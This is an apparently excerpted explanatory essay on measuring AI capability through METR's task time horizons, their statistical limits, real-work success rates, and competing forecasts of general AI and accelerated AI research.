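METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by the length of tasks a model can complete. It pays skilled professionals to do the tasks and records how long they take, then gives the same tasks to a model. A model's 50% time horizon is the human task length at which METR predicts it will succeed half the time. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* stresses that this measures how hard the tasks are, not how long the model works on them.

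The prediction comes from a curve fitted to the results, which can be written as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^b}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs for a task, $h$ is the 50% horizon, and $b$ sets how fast success falls as tasks get longer. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of about four hours. Taking the 50% figure as exactly 16 hours gives $b = 1$. The curve then predicts success on 94% of one-hour tasks, but it reaches 99% only for tasks under ten minutes. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons, because measuring them accurately would take many more tasks, most of them very short. The same model can therefore seem close to doing a person's job at one level of reliability and far from it at another.

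These horizons have grown rapidly. The table combines figures from METR (2026) with the Opus 4.6 figure that Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, reports in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (2026).

| Model | 50% horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| GPT-5 | 3.6 hours | 2.0 to 8.0 hours |
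| Claude Opus 4.5 | 5.3 hours | 2.8 to 12.2 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | about 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours |

METR corrected a modelling mistake in March 2026, lowering the values for recent models by up to 20%. Only the last row includes the correction. In the uncorrected data, the horizon doubled about every 89 days from 2024 on. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, the paper that introduced the measure, credits the growth mainly to greater reliability and better adaptation to mistakes, two of the things that sceptics say language models lack.

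In January 2026, when the longest horizon was about five hours, Cotra predicted that it would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By early March she considered that prediction much too conservative, which is a reason not to assume that progress will slow.

The confidence intervals for the newest models are wide because METR had too few hard tasks. Only 31 of the 228 tasks in its suite take a person eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those and estimated the lengths of the rest. METR (2026) found that leaving out the publicly available tasks cut Opus 4.6's horizon by 40%, and that correcting for errors in task lengths might cut the horizons of leading models by around 30%. METR regards any value above 16 hours on this suite as unreliable.

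Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data without assuming a straight-line relation between difficulty and the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Tasks that take humans 2 minutes and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI. Extending an AI's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. This means a steady doubling time can hide changes in the real rate of progress.

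The tasks are mostly software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. They come with clear instructions and a way to check the answer automatically, so they cover a small part of human work. Even within that part, success is uneven. Of the tasks that take a person 90 minutes to three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. METR found similar exponential growth in other fields but expects horizons to differ by several orders of magnitude across all valuable work.

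### From test tasks to ordinary work

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated METR's measurements. The new suite has much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Exponential growth continued on some abilities, but models did worse where the work called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new evaluations of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, although the best models' designs went from "clearly below the bar" to "borderline above the bar" within a year. Models also fell short of people at scoring philosophical arguments.

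The gap probably comes from how developers train these models. Reinforcement learning rewards a model for right answers, which is easy when a program can check them. It is much harder when success is vague or takes months to confirm, as with choosing a research direction. The research organisation Epoch AI found that AI progress sped up in 2024, but it cautions that its measurements rely heavily on programming and mathematics, where answers are easy to check.

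Companies have begun to publish figures on how well AI does real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often coding agents, models that carry out a task with software tools, completed the research tasks OpenAI staff gave them. Between March and October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks that would take four to eight. The rate varied by type of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that run finished models.

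In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam questions task horizons projected from benchmark scores. He estimates that models reach 80% success on real tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. The projected horizons are 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He also finds that OpenAI's 80% horizon grew far more slowly from June to October than those projections.

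Part of this gap arises because METR times people who are new to a project, and an expert who knows it may finish up to ten times faster. After Naam accounts for that, a factor of three or four remains. His 16-minute figure also includes an adjustment he estimated for ambiguous requests and broken tools. The choice of an 80% success threshold matters too. OpenAI's success rate on two-to-four-hour tasks doubled in seven months, which is hard to call slow, even though a tool that fails more than half the time needs constant supervision.

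Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work, with results consistent with Naam's figures. None of the models met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two that score highest on its index of AI capabilities. Current systems are therefore much broader than an image classifier and often learn quickly, but they aren't yet dependable across ordinary work. This doesn't establish that general AI is not near, because their reliability is also improving.

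### Forecasts and what they count as general AI

Published AI forecasts differ by decades, partly because they concern different events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, published by the Forecasting Research Institute in June 2026, uses a demanding definition of AGI as a system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median date was 2050 among the experts surveyed and 2047 among the superforecasters, who are people with a strong record of prediction.

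Those dates are conditional on AGI arriving before 2100, which the median expert gave an 80% chance. Someone who held these views would put the chance of AGI by 2050 at about $0.8 \times 0.5 = 40\%$. The panel answered in April and May, before Astra's results. The institute has said that recent benchmark scores suggest its median expert substantially underestimates progress.

The AI Futures Project, a small forecasting group, focuses on an earlier event, when AI systems take over AI research and accelerate it. Its 2025 scenario, *AI 2027*, described this happening within about two years. On Naam's reading, models in the scenario complete software tasks by late 2026 that would take a person months, far beyond what OpenAI and Google report. The group has since revised its forecasts. But Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that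 the group's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, wrote in November 2026 that the "intelligence explosion" seemed to be coming in 2027 after all. The magazine adds that most people who share his worries expect extreme risks in a few years, not a few months.

An AI system could automate AI research without being good at law, teaching or sales, so Kokotajlo's event could come years before the institute's. But the definitions explain only part of the gap. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion in 2027 will usually expect those systems to master other occupations soon afterwards. A median of 2050 implies that research won't speed up that much, or that the gains will spread slowly to other kinds of work.

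METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides new evidence on the first possibility. As quoted by the blogger thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, the assessment estimates that Anthropic is improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did before October 2025. METR wouldn't be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. It attributes most of the current speed-up to Anthropic's own use of AI, mainly to assist human researchers.

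Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Naam cites an analysis by the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano in which growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. METR also saw no bottleneck likely to stop progress over the next 12 months, but it isn't confident in its view of the bottlenecks, which changed several times during the work. The finding makes early dates more plausible than they were in the spring, but it covers well-specified tasks, which models were already best at.

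### Inferring too much from audio input or one score

Optimists make the opposite mistake to the goldfish argument when they treat a model that can see, hear and read as nearly general. An engineer can add an audio encoder whether general AI is two years away or fifty, so the ratio in the formula for updating odds is again close to 1. A system that combines a photo classifier with a sound classifier accepts both images and audio, but it can only choose labels from two lists. Audio-language models accept far more varied questions, but they often answer from the text and ignore the sound.

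General AI doesn't need hearing to matter. A model that accepts only text could automate much of AI research, even if it couldn't identify the sound of a doorbell. Its importance depends on the range and reliability of its work, not the range of its inputs.

Judging an AI system's general capability from one benchmark is a related mistake. Entrepreneur's *AI Benchmark Scores Don't Tell the Whole Story* recounts that Jensen Huang, who runs Nvidia, posted that "AGI has arrived" after OpenAI released Astra. Nvidia sells the chips such models run on. Ethan Mollick, a professor at the Wharton School, prefers the term "jagged AGI" for systems that exceed people at some tasks and are unreliable at others.

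Epoch AI's breakdown of the scores shows that even the leading model was uneven. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* puts Astra first overall at 166, ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 at 164. Astra set a record of 170 in mathematics but scored 164 in software engineering, behind Fable 5.1 at 167.
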